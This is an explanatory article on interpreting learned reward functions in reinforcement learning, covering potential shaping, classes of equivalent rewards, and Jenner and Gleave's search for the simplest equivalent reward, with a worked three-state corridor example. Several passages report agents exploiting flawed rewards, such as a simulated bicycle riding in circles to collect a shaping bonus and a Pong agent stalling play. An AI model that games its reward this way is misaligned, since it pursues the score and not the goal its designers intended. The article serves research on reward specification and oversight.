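# Choosing the simplest equivalent form of a learned reward function for human inspection

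## Why can one objective be written as many different reward functions?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to get as high a score as it can. The reward function is the rule that determines the score, and the designer uses it to set the agent's goal. This rule is easy to write for a board game, but nobody knows how to write it for driving a car or tidying a table, so engineers fit a reward function to data from people instead. The result is called a learned reward, and it is usually a neural network but sometimes a long table of numbers.

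Someone should check a learned reward function before an agent acts on it. Reading one is hard because infinitely many reward functions express the same objective, and most of them look nothing like it. The reason is algebraic and requires a few definitions.

### States, rewards and a three-state corridor

Researchers model the agent's environment as a Markov decision process. It has a set of *states* the agent can be in and a set of *actions* the agent can take. It also specifies the environment's *dynamics*, which are the probabilities of each next state given the current state and action. A *transition* is one step from state s by action a to state s', and it is possible if the dynamics give it a probability above zero. A reward function r(s, a, s') assigns a number to each transition.

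A sequence of transitions is a trajectory. Its *return* is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards shrunk by a *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 counts for 1 now, 0.9 one step later and 0.81 the step after that. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in each state. Because the results of an action may depend on chance, policies are compared by their expected return, and an optimal policy has the highest expected return.

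A toy environment has three states, 1, 2 and 3, in a row from left to right. The agent must move to an adjacent state at each step, so the only possible moves are 1→2, 2→1, 2→3 and 3→2. Moving from 2 to 3 earns a reward of 1, and the other moves earn 0. The discount factor γ is 0.9. The agent has a choice only in state 2. If it always goes right from there, it earns 1 on every second step, and its return from state 2 is 1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + …, or about 5.26. If it always goes left, it earns nothing, so the optimal policy is to go right.

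### Learning a reward from people

*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward function from demonstrations by finding one under which the expert's behaviour makes sense. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) presents a well-known method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL). AIRL alternates between training a classifier to distinguish the expert's transitions from the agent's and training the agent on a reward that is high where the classifier judges a transition to be the expert's. As the agent gets better at imitating the expert, the classifier has to find subtler differences. The classifier contains a learned function of the form g(s, a) + γh(s') − h(s), where g represents the reward itself and h accounts for a distortion that demonstrations cannot rule out.

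People can also compare. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, a method often shortened to DRLHP, showed people pairs of video clips of the agent, one to two seconds long, and asked which they preferred. Their model adds up the learned rewards over each clip, giving R₁ and R₂, and puts the probability that a person picks the first clip at

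e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂).

If the first clip's sum is higher by 1, the predicted chance that a person prefers it is about 73%. Training adjusts the reward function until these predictions fit the recorded choices. With 700 comparisons from people, agents nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on a set of simulated robot tasks, without access to the true reward.

Neither demonstrations nor comparisons single out one reward function. As Skalse and Abate (2024) put it informally in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a person can have several reasons for doing the same thing, so behaviour alone does not reveal the reason. Some ambiguity remains even with infinite data, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out how much for each kind of data.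 The simplest example is adding 10 to every reward in the formula above. The sums for two clips of equal length rise by the same amount, so the predicted choice does not change. Christiano and colleagues called the position of the rewards "underdetermined" for this reason and shifted them to an average of zero.

This ambiguity is often harmless. Skalse and colleagues point out that if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same optimal policy, an engineer who only wants the policy can use any of them. But the ambiguity is a problem for someone who wants to read the reward function, because the numbers they see depend on which function the learning method happened to produce.

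### Why read the reward at all?

Engineers usually test a learned reward by training an agent on it and watching what the agent does, rather than by reading the reward itself. A recorded run of the agent is called a rollout. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) describes how this test can accept a bad reward or reject a good one.

A bad rollout may come from a flawed reward or from failed training. In one experiment, Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the start of training. On the video game Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but never tried to score, so the same volley repeated endlessly. They traced the problem to a learned reward that captured only part of the true one. Someone watching only the video could equally have suspected that the agent had failed to learn.

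A learned reward can be wrong even when a rollout looks good. In an example from Gleave and colleagues, a user prefers outcome A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. The agent goes to A, as the user wants. If A becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the user's least preferred outcome.

Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, found a case of this in a grid where an agent earns 1 for stepping onto a goal block. They fitted a reward function to correct examples, and when they erased the goal block from a picture by hand, the function returned a value close to 1. It had learned a rule closer to "1 unless a goal block is visible", which matches the true rule only because the agent covers the block on arrival. A policy trained on this wrong reward scored almost as well as one trained on the true reward, even in a second grid with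 two goal blocks. Michaud and colleagues argue that the learned reward would fail badly in a world with an object that removes all the goals, because the agent would be rewarded for going to that object. They did not build such a world, but their results on the altered pictures strongly support the prediction.

Training a new agent for every candidate reward also takes a lot of computation, and Jenner and Gleave (2022) note in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* that doing so for every environment in which the reward might later be used is usually infeasible. Researchers also hope that rewards are simpler than the policies they produce. A visitor whose friend drives them to the airport cannot predict the turns but knows where the car will end up. Michaud and colleagues, who borrow this example, expect the difference in simplicity between rewards and policies to grow as agents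 become more capable. Nobody has measured this difference, and whether a reward is simpler to understand depends on the form in which it is written.

In the grid experiments, the tools that Michaud and colleagues used could detect that a reward function's output had changed, but not whether the change would affect an agent, and some large changes have no effect.

### Potential shaping

The best-known harmless change comes from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. Take any function Φ that gives each state a number, its *potential*, and add to the reward of every transition the term

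γΦ(s') − Φ(s).

*Potential shaping* changes the reward for each transition by adding the discounted potential of the state the agent enters and subtracting the potential of the state it leaves.

To see why the change is harmless, follow a trajectory through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, and write down what shaping adds to the return, discounts included:

- first step: γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)
- second step, times γ: γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)
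- third step, times γ²: γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)

The γΦ(s₁) in the first line cancels the −γΦ(s₁) in the second, γ²Φ(s₂) cancels in the same way, and so on. After T steps, only γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) is left. If the potentials are bounded, γ^T Φ(s_T) goes to zero as T grows, leaving −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the first state. The agent does not choose where it starts, so every policy gains or loses the same amount from a given start, and the order of the policies stays the same. The argument does not use the environment's probabilities, so it holds in any environment with the same states and discount factor. Because the shift is equal for good and bad policies, a nearly optimal policy also stays nearly optimal, as Klassen (2016) notes in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides on the 1999 paper.

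Ng and his co-authors were concerned that the bonuses engineers add to guide an agent towards its goal during training sometimes backfire. Klassen describes how, in 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded a simulated bicycle for riding towards a target but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent learned to ride in circles, 20 to 50 metres in radius, around the starting point. The same problem can arise in the corridor. If we add a bonus of 2 to the move 1→2 to encourage the agent to go right, and leave the other rewards unchanged, a trip left and back from state 2 earns 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, while a trip right and back still earns 1. The agent's best plan is then to move back and forth between 1 and 2 for ever. A potential prevents this by taking the bonus away again when the agent retreats.

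Shaping is also the only addition with a general guarantee. Ng and colleagues proved that when the dynamics are unknown, no other additive change always keeps the optimal policies. For any other added term, in the wording of Gleave and colleagues, some reward and some dynamics exist for which the optimal policies before and after the change have no member in common. (Multiplying all rewards by a positive constant is safe too, but that is scaling, and adds nothing. Adding a constant c to every reward is shaping in disguise, with Φ equal to c/(γ − 1) in every state.)

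Assuming total ignorance of the dynamics is strong, since an engineer usually knows at least that a robot cannot jump across the room. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) weakens this assumption by allowing for knowledge that certain transitions are impossible. It shows that shaping is still the only addition that is safe for every reward function, as long as the agent might have different actions for reaching different next states. Someone who knows the dynamics fully and doesn't expect them to change can treat more reward functions as equivalent.

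### The corridor in disguise

Now give the three states of the corridor the potentials Φ = (0, 5, 10).

| Move | Original reward | Added term, 0.9Φ(s') − Φ(s) | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1→2 | 0 | 4.5 − 0 = 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 2→1 | 0 | 0 − 5 = −5 | −5 |
| 2→3 | 1 | 9 − 5 = 4 | 5 |
| 3→2 | 0 | 4.5 − 10 = −5.5 | −5.5 |

Someone who saw only the last column would think the objective was to go right everywhere, never go left, and above all not leave state 3. The original reward neither rewards nor penalizes three of the four moves. Yet the agent's best policy is the same. From state 2, always going right now has a return of about 0.26 instead of 5.26, and going left has a return of −5 instead of 0. Both returns have dropped by exactly 5, the potential of state 2.

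Something must survive the disguise, or the two columns could not favour the same behaviour. Compare the two round trips from state 2. Going right and back earns r₂₃ + 0.9·r₃₂; going left and back earns r₂₁ + 0.9·r₁₂. Both trips start in state 2 and end there two steps later, so shaping adds the same amount to each, and the difference

(r₂₃ + 0.9·r₃₂) − (r₂₁ + 0.9·r₁₂)

cannot move. For the original rewards it is 1 − 0 = 1. For the shaped rewards it is (5 − 4.95) − (−5 + 4.05) = 0.05 + 0.95 = 1. Jenner and colleagues call a difference of this kind the *curl* of the reward, after a similar quantity in vector calculus.

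In the corridor, shaping leaves only this number fixed. The count of variables suggests as much, since there are four rewards and three freely chosen potentials, which leaves one quantity. Jenner and colleagues prove that a reward function with zero curl is pure shaping in environments where any two moves out of the same state can lead to a common state one step later. The corridor meets this condition, since both moves out of state 2 can be followed by a move back to 2. Two corridor reward functions with the same number therefore differ only by shaping. All the reward functions with the number 1 form one *equivalence class*. This class includes the rewards 0, −1, 0, 0, which express the objective as a prohibition on stepping from 2 to 1.

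The potentials (0, 5, 10) are an arbitrary choice, but learning methods can produce shaped rewards without anyone choosing a potential. Fu and colleagues show that a plain version of their classifier, without the separate h, learns a reward that scores each action by how much worse it is than the expert's own. In a deterministic environment, this equals the true reward plus shaping, with the expert's future return as the potential. Including h absorbs the shaping and keeps it out of g, though they prove this only for deterministic environments that meet a further technical condition, and for rewards that depend on the current state alone. When a reward is learned from comparisons, the people making them can also introduce shaping. In the driving game Enduro, Christiano and colleagues found that people tended to favour any progress towards overtaking another car, although the points come from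 the overtaking itself.

Every reward function in an equivalence class favours the same policies, so Jenner and Gleave propose searching the class for the one that is easiest for a person to read. They then display it instead of the original learned reward function.

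## Which reward functions may safely be treated as the same?

Anyone searching an equivalence class for its most readable member must first decide which reward functions belong to the class. Several choices are reasonable. A wider class contains more candidates, so its simplest member is at least as simple as that of any narrower class inside it. But the members of a wider class have less in common, and a reader can rely on the simplified reward only for what all the members share. For example, if the class holds every reward function with the same best policy in one building, the reader can learn from the simplified version only what the best behaviour is in that building.

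For each use of a reward function, such as computing an optimal policy, Skalse and colleagues group together all the reward functions that give the same result. They use these groups to judge whether a kind of data is good enough for a given use, but the groups also apply to simplification. A rewriting is safe for a use if it never moves a reward function out of its group.

### From potential shaping to anything with the same best policy

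The narrowest class in common use allows only potential shaping, which shifts every policy's return from a given start state by the same amount. In tasks that end, shaping leaves a term for the last state, and discounting doesn't shrink this term to zero if the episode stops after a few steps. Skalse and colleagues therefore require the potential to be 0 in every state that ends the episode. Suppose the corridor task stopped as soon as the agent left state 2, with a reward of 1 for going right and 0 for going left. A potential of 2 on state 1 alone would add 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 to the reward for going left, making left the better move.

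*Positive scaling* multiplies every reward by the same positive number. It preserves the ranking of policies in every environment and for every discount factor, but it changes the gaps between policies, which matters for an agent that chooses its actions with some randomness.

The next rewriting depends on chance in the environment. Imagine a robot that throws a ball at a hoop and scores half the time. One reward function gives 2 for a hit and 0 for a miss, and another gives 1 for either. A throw is worth 1 on average under both, so no policy gains or loses if we swap one for the other. Skalse and colleagues call this *S'-redistribution*, after the symbol S' for the random next state. It moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action and keeps the average the same:

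E[R₁(s, a, S')] = E[R₂(s, a, S')] for every state s and action a,

where E is the average over next states, weighted by the environment's probabilities. An impossible transition has no weight in this average, so S'-redistribution can give it any reward at all. In the corridor every move has a certain outcome, and impossible transitions are the only ones that S'-redistribution can touch. One example is choosing to go right from state 2 and landing in state 1.

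The robot's first reward function suggests that the goal is to hit the hoop, and the second suggests that the goal is to throw. A simplicity cost that averages the squared rewards would choose the second, because its average is 1 and the first's is 2. The reader would then no longer see that hits matter.

In a fixed environment, applying any of the three rewritings leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. Skalse and Abate prove that, for given dynamics and a given discount factor, two reward functions rank all policies, not just the best ones, in the same order of expected return exactly when they differ by potential shaping, positive scaling and S'-redistribution.

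The corridor is small enough to show why. Let the agent go right with probability p whenever it is in state 2. Each visit to state 2 begins a round trip of two steps, and with discounting the endless series of trips counts as about 5.26 trips. Write L for the value of a trip to the left, r₂₁ + 0.9·r₁₂, and K for the number that shaping cannot change, which is the value of a trip to the right minus L. The expected return from state 2 is then

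5.26 × (L + p × K).

Shaping changes L but not K, and scaling multiplies both by the same positive number. The order of the policies depends only on whether K is positive, negative or zero, which determines whether a larger p is better, worse or irrelevant. Larger environments have more numbers like K, but the reasoning is similar. The expected return is still a sum of rewards, each weighted by how often (with discounting) the policy makes that transition. These frequencies are restricted in two ways. An agent that enters a state must also leave it, so shaping doesn't change the order of the policies. The environment also fixes the odds of each outcome, so S'-redistribution doesn't change the order either.

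*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) bases a distance measure for reward functions on this theorem. Two reward functions that give the same ordering of policies have distance zero, even if their values look very different.

Some uses need only the best policy, and for these a still wider class is enough. An *optimality-preserving transformation* starts from any function Ψ that gives each state a number, which will be the value of that state under the new reward R₂. The new rewards must then satisfy

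E[R₂(s, a, S') + γΨ(S')] ≤ Ψ(s),

with equality for the actions that were optimal before and strict inequality for all others. The best actions stay best, and how bad the others are is left open. If Ψ is 0 everywhere, for example, the optimal actions must earn 0 on average and every other action can earn any negative amount.

In the corridor this freedom adds nothing, because the only choice is between two moves and the best policy determines how they rank. If the agent can also wait in state 2, one permitted reward function gives 0 for going right, −1 for waiting and −100 for going left. Another gives 0 for going right, −100 for waiting and −1 for going left. Both have the same best policy, but they differ on what to do if something blocks the way to state 3. The user in the example from Gleave and colleagues had this problem when outcome A became unreachable. Skalse and Abate prove that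 such pairs exist in all but the most trivial environments.

There are two more reasons to be wary of the widest class. Training algorithms often fail to find the best policy, so Skalse and colleagues suggest that it may be prudent to preserve the whole order of policies. The class also always contains the reward function that gives 0 for every optimal action and −1 for every other action. This function is a list of correct actions, so a person who reads it is reading the policy, even though the function looks very simple.

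| Rewriting | What it preserves | What must not change |
|---|---|---|
| Potential shaping | The order of all policies | The discount factor |
| Positive scaling | The order of all policies | Nothing |
| S'-redistribution | The order of all policies | The transition probabilities |
| Optimality-preserving transformation | The optimal policies | The transition probabilities and the discount factor |

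### What the data leave open

A person simplifying a learned reward may want to know how much of what they remove came from the data. Skalse and colleagues worked this out for several kinds of data, assuming that the data are unlimited and that the learning method is based on a correct model of how people produce them.

For demonstrations, a common assumption is that the expert is *Boltzmann-rational*, which means that the expert makes mistakes, but makes costly mistakes less often. The probability of an action is proportional to

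e^(βA),

where A is the action's expected return minus that of the best action, and β measures how consistent the expert is. In the corridor, one trip to the left costs the expert 1. With β = 1, the expert therefore goes right from state 2 about 73% of the time. Under the shaped rewards 4.5, −5, 5 and −5.5 a trip to the left still costs 1, and the expert still goes right 73% of the time. If we double the original rewards, the figure rises to 88%. A learning method that knows β can recover the scale of the reward from such an expert, but no number of demonstrations will reveal the shaping. The general theorem is that these demonstrations determine the reward up to shaping and S'-redistribution, and leave nothing else open apart from the rewards in places the expert can never reach.

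Neither rewriting changes the order of the policies, so both are harmless to someone who will use the reward in the same environment. A wrong guess at β is also harmless, because it only scales the learned reward. But Skalse and Abate prove that no other mistake about a Boltzmann-rational expert is guaranteed to preserve the order, and real people are not exactly Boltzmann-rational. Simplification cannot repair such an error. The simplified reward favours the same wrong behaviour as the learned one, and an inspector needs to see that behaviour.

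*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) extends the result to continuous environments, where states and actions might be the positions and forces of a robot arm. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour study experts who maximise their return plus a bonus for acting randomly, in tasks with a fixed number of steps. The rewards depend on the state and the action but not on the next state, so S'-redistribution cannot arise. They prove that demonstrations then determine the reward up to shaping and changes in situations that occur with probability zero. When the reward is a weighted sum of known features, the squared error in the weights falls in proportion to one over the number of demonstrations. This error excludes combinations of weights that do not affect the expert's behaviour, because extra demonstrations do not help determine them.

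Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also show that every class of this kind contains a reward function they call *myopic*, which is a constant times the logarithm of the probability that the expert takes each action. For the corridor expert who goes right 73% of the time, the myopic reward is log 0.73 = −0.31 for going right from state 2, log 0.27 = −1.31 for going left, and 0 for the two forced moves. The difference between the trips is 1, as it must be. An agent with this reward does not need to look ahead, because the immediate rewards already account for the future. This reward is a poor choice for a human reader because it only restates the expert's policy. So even the narrowest class, whose members can all safely replace one another, contains reward functions that defeat the purpose of reading a reward.

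Comparisons reveal more about a reward function than demonstrations do. Skalse and colleagues consider people who compare fragments of behaviour, discount later rewards, and make mistakes at the rate given by Christiano and colleagues' formula. Unlimited comparisons of this kind determine the reward of every possible transition exactly, leaving only the rewards of impossible transitions undetermined. An empty fragment has a return of 0, so if people prefer a single transition to it 73% of the time, that transition's reward is 1. The same comparison can be made for every possible transition.

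Nobody collects data by comparing single steps against nothing. Christiano and colleagues showed people pairs of clips, and when all the clips have the same length, we can change the reward function in more ways without changing the predicted choices. Suppose people in the corridor only ever compare clips of two steps, and the model adds up the rewards without discounting. Every such clip contains one move out of state 2 and one move into it. We can then add any number to both moves out of state 2, and any other number to both moves into it, without changing a single predicted choice, because the total reward of every clip rises by the same amount. Skalse and colleagues leave to future work how much the reward function can change in general when the length of the clips is limited.

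Comparisons of whole trajectories from the start cannot rule out shaping whose potential is the same in all starting states, because such shaping changes both trajectories' returns by the same amount. People who never made a mistake would reveal less than people who do, because the rate of mistakes shows how large the difference between two fragments is, while perfect answers show only which is better. If we know only that someone prefers A to B and B to C, we don't know whether they would choose B or an even chance of A or C. So in environments with chance, error-free comparisons may not even determine the best policy.

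These results suggest that the explanation for clutter in a learned reward depends on where the reward came from. Demonstrations contain no information about shaping, so any shaping in a reward learned from them comes from the learning method, for example from the neural network's random initial weights. Removing that shaping loses no information from the demonstrations.

When a reward is learned from comparisons, shaping has more possible causes. There may have been too few comparisons, or the clips may have been too similar in length. The shaping may also reflect people's preferences, as in the driving game Enduro, where they favoured progress towards overtaking another car. In that case, more comparisons will reinforce the shaping in the learned reward. Removing it is still safe for the agent's policy, but the simplified reward will no longer predict which of two clips people prefer. Removal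 therefore suits an inspector who wants to know what the agent will do, but not one who wants to check whether the model has captured the human judges' preferences.

### When the environment changes

S'-redistribution is safe only for the transition probabilities used to calculate the averages. If the robot's aim improves from 50% to 90%, the average reward for a throw rises from 1 to 1.8 under the reward function that gives 2 for a hit, but stays at 1 under the one that gives 1 for every throw. If the robot could instead do something worth 1.5 under both, throwing would be the better choice only under the first.

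Skalse and colleagues prove that an S'-redistribution of the true reward can do unlimited damage when the environment changes after training. Their result covers every state-action pair whose outcome probabilities differ between the training environment and the later one. For any true reward function and any choice of average rewards for those pairs, some S'-redistribution is impossible to detect in the training environment and has exactly those average rewards in the later one.

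In the corridor, suppose that the floor becomes slippery after training, and that one attempt in ten to go right from state 2 ends in state 1. During training this never happened, so the data said nothing about its reward, and the learned reward function might return −100 for it. The average reward for going right is now

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−100) = −9.1,

and the agent's best plan is to go left. The true reward for slipping is 0, so the agent ought to go right as before. A simplification that allows S'-redistribution makes this worse for the reader. It would replace the −100 by 0, because the transition was impossible when the learning took place, and the person checking the reward would see no sign of the trouble.

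Skalse and Abate show that the environments need to differ in only one place for this to happen. Their result holds for every kind of data that S'-redistribution leaves unchanged, including data from all the standard models of an expert, and the learned reward can then be as far from the true one as the STARC measure allows. But this is a worst-case result. If the agent slipped only once in a thousand attempts, the learned reward for slipping would have to be about −10,000 to have the same effect, and a learning method that keeps its outputs small is unlikely to produce such a number. The theorem establishes that the data do not rule it out, but experiments are needed to find how often learned rewards go wrong in this way.

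The theorem also depends on rewards that vary with the next state. An engineer can avoid it by allowing the reward to depend only on the state and the action, which leaves nothing to redistribute across next states. But this removes the ambiguity only by assuming that the true reward has this form. If the robot's true reward is 2 for a hit and 0 for a miss, and it hits half the time, the only state-action reward with the same average is 1 per throw, which is wrong once the robot's aim changes.

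Shaping doesn't have this weakness, because the proof that it is harmless doesn't use the transition probabilities. But shaping alone gives a narrow class of equivalent rewards. An engineer who knows that a robot moves one square at a time on a grid, but not where the walls are or how often the wheels slip, might hope that knowing how the robot moves makes other additions to the reward safe and allows simpler rewards.

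Jenner and colleagues' theorem rules this out wherever the agent might have separate actions for reaching different next states. Here, an addition is safe if it preserves the optimal policies for every original reward function and for all dynamics that fit what the engineer knows.

The proof constructs a counterexample for any added term that isn't shaping. Such a term has different totals on some pair of endless paths from the same state. In an environment where the agent can pick either path, the original reward can be chosen to slightly favour the one with the smaller total. The added term then outweighs that advantage and changes the best policy. The bonus of 2 for moving from 1 to 2 in the corridor failed in this way.

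The condition about separate actions excludes cases in which the agent has no control. If the agent must toss a coin at the start and cannot affect the result, a prize for heads changes none of its decisions, even though the prize is not shaping. The agent does have control on a grid with unknown walls, so the theorem applies there. Someone who wants a simplified reward to stay valid when the walls move should therefore use only shaping and scaling to simplify it. If they know that the robot cannot jump across the room, they can avoid displaying rewards for jumps, but they still cannot add anything other than shaping.

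### When the discount factor changes

Even the shaping term γΦ(s') − Φ(s) cancels along a trajectory only if the agent uses the same discount factor γ. If a reward function contains shaping for γ = 0.9 and an engineer trains an agent on it with γ = 0.99, some of the shaping remains.

In the corridor we can calculate how much. On a trip from state 2 to state 3 and back, the potential of state 3 enters as 0.9Φ(3) on the way in and as −0.99Φ(3) on the way out, so −0.09Φ(3) is left over. The trip to state 1 leaves over −0.09Φ(1) in the same way, and the terms for state 2 are equal on both trips. The difference between the two trips was 1 and is now

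1 − 0.09 × (Φ(3) − Φ(1)).

| Potential (Φ(1), Φ(2), Φ(3)) | Rewards for 1→2, 2→1, 2→3, 3→2 | Right trip minus left trip, γ = 0.9 | Right trip minus left trip, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 5, 10) | 4.5, −5, 5, −5.5 | 1 | 0.1 |
| (0, 10, 20) | 9, −10, 9, −11 | 1 | −0.8 |

With the first shaping, the agent still goes right, but the advantage of going right over left is a tenth of what it was. With the second, left becomes the better move from state 2, where always going left now has a return of about −55 and always going right about −95. The second potential rises towards the rewarded move, as it would if someone had wanted to encourage progress.

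The smaller the change in γ, the larger the potential must be to reverse the best move. If the agent used 0.91 instead of 0.99, Φ(3) would have to exceed Φ(1) by more than 100. Skalse and Abate prove that if the data cannot be used to detect shaping, and the reward is later used with a different discount factor, however small the change, the data do not guarantee the right optimal policy. The only exceptions are environments where the agent's actions do not affect what happens next.

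The same difficulty arises earlier if the learning method assumes the wrong discount factor for the expert, and Skalse and Abate show that this mistake also removes the guarantee. The mistake is easy to make because most methods assume that people discount by a constant factor γ per step. Many behavioural studies suggest that people instead discount hyperbolically, steeply at first and then more and more slowly, which no single γ can describe.

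A learned reward should be simplified using the γ that the agent will be trained with. Suppose the learned reward is the last row of the table and the agent will be trained with γ = 0.99. An inspector who simplifies with γ = 0.9 can reduce the four numbers to a reward of 1 for moving from 2 to 3, and will expect the agent to go right. With γ = 0.99, the same numbers reduce to a reward of 0.8 for moving from 2 to 1, and the agent will go left.

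## How is the simplest equivalent reward found by search?

To simplify a learned reward r by Jenner and Gleave's method, an inspector chooses a rule for which reward functions count as equivalent and a simplicity cost J, a number that is low when a reward function is easy to read. A computer then searches r's equivalence class for the reward function with the lowest J. Jenner and Gleave, who first presented the method at a NeurIPS workshop in 2021, call it reward preprocessing because it happens before the reward is displayed.

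The method works with any equivalence rule, but they use potential shaping alone. Shaped rewards stay equivalent when the environment changes, and they are easy to search. Every potential Φ produces an equivalent reward function, so the computer can try any potential and never has to check whether the result still belongs to the class. (If episodes end, it has to keep the potential of the final states at 0.)

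They leave out positive scaling because their displays can show rewards of any size. Including it would also break the search. Multiplying every reward by 0.001 cuts their average size to a thousandth, and this can be repeated forever, so no member of the class has the lowest cost. The search would head towards a reward function of zeros, which makes all behaviour equally good. Someone who wants to ignore scale has to fix it with another condition. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026), a study of the rewards that make a demonstrator's behaviour optimal, requires the rewards to be non-negative and to add up to 1. This would not help here, because a sparsity cost compares the sums of the rewards' sizes, and the condition makes those sums equal. In the corridor, a better condition would be to fix the number that shaping cannot change at 1.

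### Sparsity and smoothness

Jenner and Gleave try two kinds of simplicity cost. The *sparsity cost* is the average, over transitions drawn from some distribution D, of

f(r(s, a, s')), where f(x) is either |x| or log(1 + |x|).

A sparse reward function is 0 on most transitions, so a reader only needs to inspect the few that remain. The number of non-zero rewards is the most direct measure of sparsity, but a search that works by small improvements cannot use it, because a step in the right direction, such as shrinking a reward from 5 to 4.9, leaves the count unchanged. Learned rewards also contain noise, and usually no potential makes most of them exactly 0.

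Both versions of f fall as a reward shrinks. Reducing a reward by 0.1 lowers |x| by the same amount whether the reward is large or small, but lowers the logarithm more when the reward is small. The logarithm therefore gives a lower total for one large reward than for several small ones with the same sum.

The *smoothness cost* applies the same two functions to the change in reward from one step to the next. It is the average of

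f(r(s₀, a₀, s₁) − r(s₁, a₁, s₂))

over pairs of consecutive transitions. It suits a reader who sees the reward as a curve over time. If the curve varies slowly, the reader can follow its trend and doesn't need to examine each step.

Neither cost captures everything that makes a reward function readable. For example, a reward function that gives 3 everywhere in one half of a building and 7 everywhere in the other is easy to understand, though none of its values is 0. Jenner and Gleave therefore look for costs where a low value means that the reward function is easy to read, even if a high value does not mean that it is hard to read. They suggest running the search once for each cost and showing the user all the results, with the lowest-cost ones first if the costs are on comparable scales.

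The right cost function also depends on the display. For a picture that shows the reward of each transition, it helps if most rewards are 0. For a display that highlights the parts of the agent's input that affect the reward, it would help more if the reward depended on few parts.

### Gradient descent on the potential

The search itself is ordinary gradient descent, the procedure that also trains neural networks. It repeatedly changes a set of numbers by a small amount in the direction that lowers a cost. Here the numbers describe the potential Φ. In a small grid, Φ can be a table with one entry per state. When there are too many states to list, Jenner and Gleave use a small neural network, or sometimes a linear function. The computer repeats four steps:

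1. Draw transitions from D.
2. Evaluate the learned reward function r on each of them.
3. Add γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to each value and compute the cost of the results.
4. Adjust Φ slightly to lower the cost.

This loop doesn't change r. It uses the slopes of the cost and the potential but only the values of r, so r can be a neural network, a table or a program of any kind. Jenner and Gleave describe the method as treating the learned reward as a black box.

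In the corridor, one step of the search starts from the disguised rewards 4.5, −5, 5 and −5.5 for the moves 1→2, 2→1, 2→3 and 3→2, with Φ at 0 in every state. The cost is the sum of the rewards' absolute values, which is 20. Raising Φ(1) by a small amount ε changes the reward for leaving state 1 from 4.5 to 4.5 − ε and the reward for entering it from −5 to −5 + 0.9ε. Both rewards move towards 0, so the cost falls by 1.9ε. Lowering Φ(3) by ε also reduces the cost by 1.9ε. A small change to Φ(2) leaves the cost the same because its effects on the four moves cancel.

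If each potential changes in proportion to its effect on the sum of the rewards' absolute values, with a step size of 1, the new potentials are (1.9, 0, −1.9). The rewards become 2.6, −3.29, 3.29 and −3.6, whose absolute values add up to 12.78. A second step of the same size reduces the sum to 5.56. Later steps have to be smaller, because a third step of that size would push some rewards past 0.

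### The simplest forms of the corridor

How far can the total fall? The number that shaping cannot change gives a limit. For every equivalent reward function,

1 = r₂₃ + 0.9·r₃₂ − r₂₁ − 0.9·r₁₂.

The right-hand side is at most |r₂₃| + 0.9|r₃₂| + |r₂₁| + 0.9|r₁₂|, which is at most the sum of the four absolute values, so that sum is at least 1. It equals 1 only if r₃₂ and r₁₂ are 0, because nonzero values would add more to the sum than to the right-hand side. Then r₂₃ − r₂₁ = 1, with r₂₃ ≥ 0 and r₂₁ ≤ 0.

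The original reward function, which gives +1 for 2→3, meets these conditions. So does one that gives −1 for 2→1, and so does any mixture that gives *a* for 2→3 and *a* − 1 for 2→1, with *a* between 0 and 1. They all have the same absolute sparsity cost, so they are equally simple by this measure, but the first expresses the objective as a reward, the second as a penalty, and the mixtures as both.

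The logarithmic cost is more selective. Multiplying out the four factors (1 + |r|) gives at least 1 plus the sum of the sizes, so the product is at least 2. It equals 2 only when a single reward is non-zero and has size 1. The sum of the logarithms is therefore lowest for the pure prize and the pure prohibition, which tie, and higher for every mixture.

For the smoothness cost we need the pairs of consecutive moves. There are six: 1→2 can precede 2→1 or 2→3, 3→2 can precede either of the same two, 2→1 can only precede 1→2, and 2→3 can only precede 3→2. With equal weights and the absolute version of f, the lowest cost goes to reward functions that give both moves on the right side, 2→3 and 3→2, 0.526 more than both moves on the left. The figure is 1/1.9, because a trip to the right then earns 0.526 + 0.9 × 0.526 = 1 more than a trip to the left. To prove that nothing is smoother, write the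 fixed number as

1 = 0.95·[(r₂₃ − r₁₂) + (r₃₂ − r₂₁)] + 0.05·[(r₁₂ − r₂₁) + (r₂₃ − r₃₂)].

All four differences occur among the six pairs, so the total change over the pairs is at least 1/0.95, or about 1.05. The total reaches this minimum only if the two differences in the last bracket are 0, so that the two moves on each side earn the same reward.

The smoothest form is also not unique, because adding the same constant to every reward counts as shaping and leaves the differences between rewards unchanged. For example, "0.526 on the right, 0 on the left" and "0 on the right, −0.526 on the left" have the same smoothness cost.

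| Form | Rewards for 1→2, 2→1, 2→3, 3→2 | Sum of sizes | Sum of log(1 + size) | Total change over six pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disguised | 4.5, −5, 5, −5.5 | 20 | 7.16 | 41 |
| Prize | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 0.69 | 3 |
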